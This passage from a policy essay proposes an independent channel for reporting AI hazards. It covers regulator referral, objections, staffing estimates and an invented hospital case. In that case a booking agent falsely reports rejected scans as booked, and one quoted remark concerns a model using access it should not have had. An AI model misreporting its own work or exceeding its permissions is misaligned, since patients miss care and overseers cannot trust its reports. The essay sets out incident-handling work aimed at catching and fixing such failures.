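The developer should answer a report by stating whether it can reproduce the problem, what users can do in the meantime and when it expects to make a change, and an acknowledgement alone should not count as an answer.

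The public record should give the date of each notice and reply, and the results of the channel's own tests before and after any repair, instead of a label like CERT/CC's "Unknown". An entry such as "False in 9 of 200 tests in March, 1 of 200 in April" is more useful than "fixed".

Accascina's rule for publication is a sound default. Reports stay confidential, but their lessons become public, and any exception is narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not make the final decision.

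### Referral to a body that can compel

If a developer ignores a serious hazard or refuses to deal with it, the channel should refer the case to an authority with legal power, without naming the finder unless she agrees. It should warn the developer before doing so. If the channel referred every report, developers would treat it as a branch of the regulator and say as little as possible.

The authority should have to reply in writing within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and give reasons if it decides to do nothing. Having to give reasons might not have changed the FAA's refusal to move the helicopter route near Washington, but it would have left a record that others could challenge.

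Finding an authority that can act on a report is harder. The FDA can act on a medical device, and the EU's AI Office can investigate a general-purpose model. In the United States, there may be no regulator that can order a repair to a hospital's AI booking agent. The channel could then only publish the report, and it should tell the finder this at the start.

### Objections

Longpre and colleagues warn that attackers may try to steal a central store of unrepaired flaws. FLARE-AI keeps nothing, but a coordinator that follows cases must keep some information. To limit what the channel holds, the finder could send the working attack straight to the developer, while the channel kept a description and its test results on a separate system. The channel should also refuse to store dangerous output, such as instructions for a weapon. Some risk would remain, which is the strongest reason to give only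 a few staff access to open cases.

A developer can test for a fault found by a rival if it knows the behaviour, the conditions that produce it and a precaution, without knowing how the rival trained its model or when a product will launch. Limiting warnings to this information could help address the concerns of developers, who may worry that the channel will reveal their trade secrets, and of competition lawyers, who dislike rivals sharing information. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates a formal notice to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and others. The channel should also separate the two, with a confidential file for each company and a common warning that contains none of their secrets. A company that never reports anything would still receive the warnings,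 which is unfair to its rivals but good for its users.

A channel funded by developers might treat them leniently, even if the law fixes the levy, because staff who deal with the same companies every week may come to share their views. Publishing how quickly each developer responds would make favouritism easier to spot, as would an outside review of a sample of the cases that staff declined.

Some reporters will want publicity. A security company can use a neutral body's notice as an advertisement, and a developer could file complaints about a rival. Their reports can look damning without revealing a real flaw. The channel should ask reporters about their financial interests, credit them only after its staff have reproduced the problem, and publish the number of tests. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues propose could settle the remaining disputes. The channel should never reject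 a report because of its motive alone, since a reporter who wants attention can still be right.

The last objection is that there may be nothing to fix. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that there is "no patch to issue" when a model uses access it should not have had. He still supports SAFE, because other organisations running similar agents need to know about the behaviour. Even if nobody can retrain the model soon, a deployer can remove a permission, add a human check or stop using the agent for one task. Since a threat to publish cannot speed up a fix that no one knows how to make, the deadline in such cases should apply to the advice on these measures.

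### How many analysts?

Suppose, using invented figures, that the channel receives 40,000 reports a year. A form and some simple software screen out 60 per cent as spam, duplicates or unrelated complaints. An analyst spends five minutes on each of the remaining 16,000 and picks one in ten for a full investigation, which takes eight hours on average.

hours = (16,000 × 5 / 60) + (1,600 × 8) = 1,333 + 12,800 = 14,133

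If each analyst has 1,600 working hours a year for cases, the channel needs about nine analysts. That number could rise quickly if AI makes reports easier to write, but how quickly depends on what the new reports contain.

| | Reports | Read by an analyst | Full investigations | Hours | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 | 14,133 | 9 |
| Five times the reports, same pass rates | 200,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 70,667 | 44 |
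| Five times the reports, no more full investigations | 200,000 | 80,000 | 1,600 | 19,467 | 12 |

The channel could therefore handle a flood of obviously worthless reports with only about three more analysts. A flood of real problems, or of false reports that pass the first review, would require about 35 more. Improving that first review would help the channel most, for example by asking for the evidence that best separates a real failure from an invented one.

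The result depends heavily on the assumed average of eight hours per full investigation, because full investigations take up 91 per cent of the time in the starting case. If they averaged 16 hours, which is quite possible when several developers dispute a finding, the channel would need about 17 analysts. The workload is also large by current standards. CERT/CC published about one note every two days in summer 2026, and 1,600 investigations a year would be roughly nine times that rate, though many would never lead to a notice.

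Nobody reads the 24,000 reports that the software rejects, and some of them will describe real hazards. Checking a random 2 per cent, or 480 reports, would take only 40 hours a year and would show how often the filter is wrong.

### One report from day 0 to publication

The hospital's missing scans can show how the parts would work together. The developers Alder and Birch are invented, as are the results.

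**On Monday, day 0,** the clerk discovers that the agent recorded 12 scans as booked when the booking system had rejected them. The hospital rebooks the patients, tells its supplier, and fills in the channel's short form, asking not to be named.

**Day 1.** An analyst reads the report, sends an acknowledgement and phones the clerk. She asks the hospital to save its logs and to remove patients' names before sending any. She classes the case as a near miss with no attacker, so the hazard itself need not be kept secret. She also warns that the hospital has already told the supplier who complained.

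**Day 3.** With the supplier's help, the analyst builds a mock booking system that rejects every request. The agent runs on Alder's model and falsely reports success in 9 of 200 attempts. The supplier also sells a version that runs on Birch's model, and that version falsely reports success in 14 of 200.

On **day 4**, the channel sends both developers the test and the results, and asks for an answer by day 18. The supplier warns all its hospital customers to compare the agent's bookings with those in the booking system.

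**Day 8.** The channel publishes the same precaution, without naming a company, for anyone who uses an AI agent to make appointments. Over the next week, hospitals in Ireland and Germany check their records and find 31 more missing appointments between them. The analyst adds these to the same case.

**Day 15.** Alder replies that it can reproduce the problem and plans to fix it in its next model. In the meantime, it suggests an instruction that makes the agent quote a booking number. With that instruction, the analyst sees one false report in 200 attempts.

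**Day 18.** Birch has not answered. The analyst telephones its security team and writes to its head of safety.

On day 25, Birch has still not replied. The analyst sends a third notice, explaining that the channel will refer the case in three days and will record the lack of a reply when it publishes.

Birch also sells its model in Europe, so on day 28 the channel sends the case to the EU's scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office. The channel includes the reports from Ireland and Germany but leaves out the hospitals' names. If the panel decides that missed appointments do not pose a risk at EU level, the channel asks for its reasons.

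On day 36, the supplier updates both versions so that its software looks up each appointment in the hospital's system before the agent can report success. The analyst runs 300 rejected requests on each version and sees no false reports, so she can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of false reports in the mock system is now below one in 100. Other suppliers that use Birch's model may lack this check.

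On **day 49**, the channel publishes its notice, 45 days after it first wrote to the developers. The notice describes the failure, the 43 missing appointments and the supplier's repair. Alder's entry gives the results before and after its interim instruction. Birch's entry lists three unanswered notices, 14 false reports in 200 tests and the date of the tests. The analyst attaches the mock booking system so a hospital using Birch's model through another supplier can run the test itself the same day.
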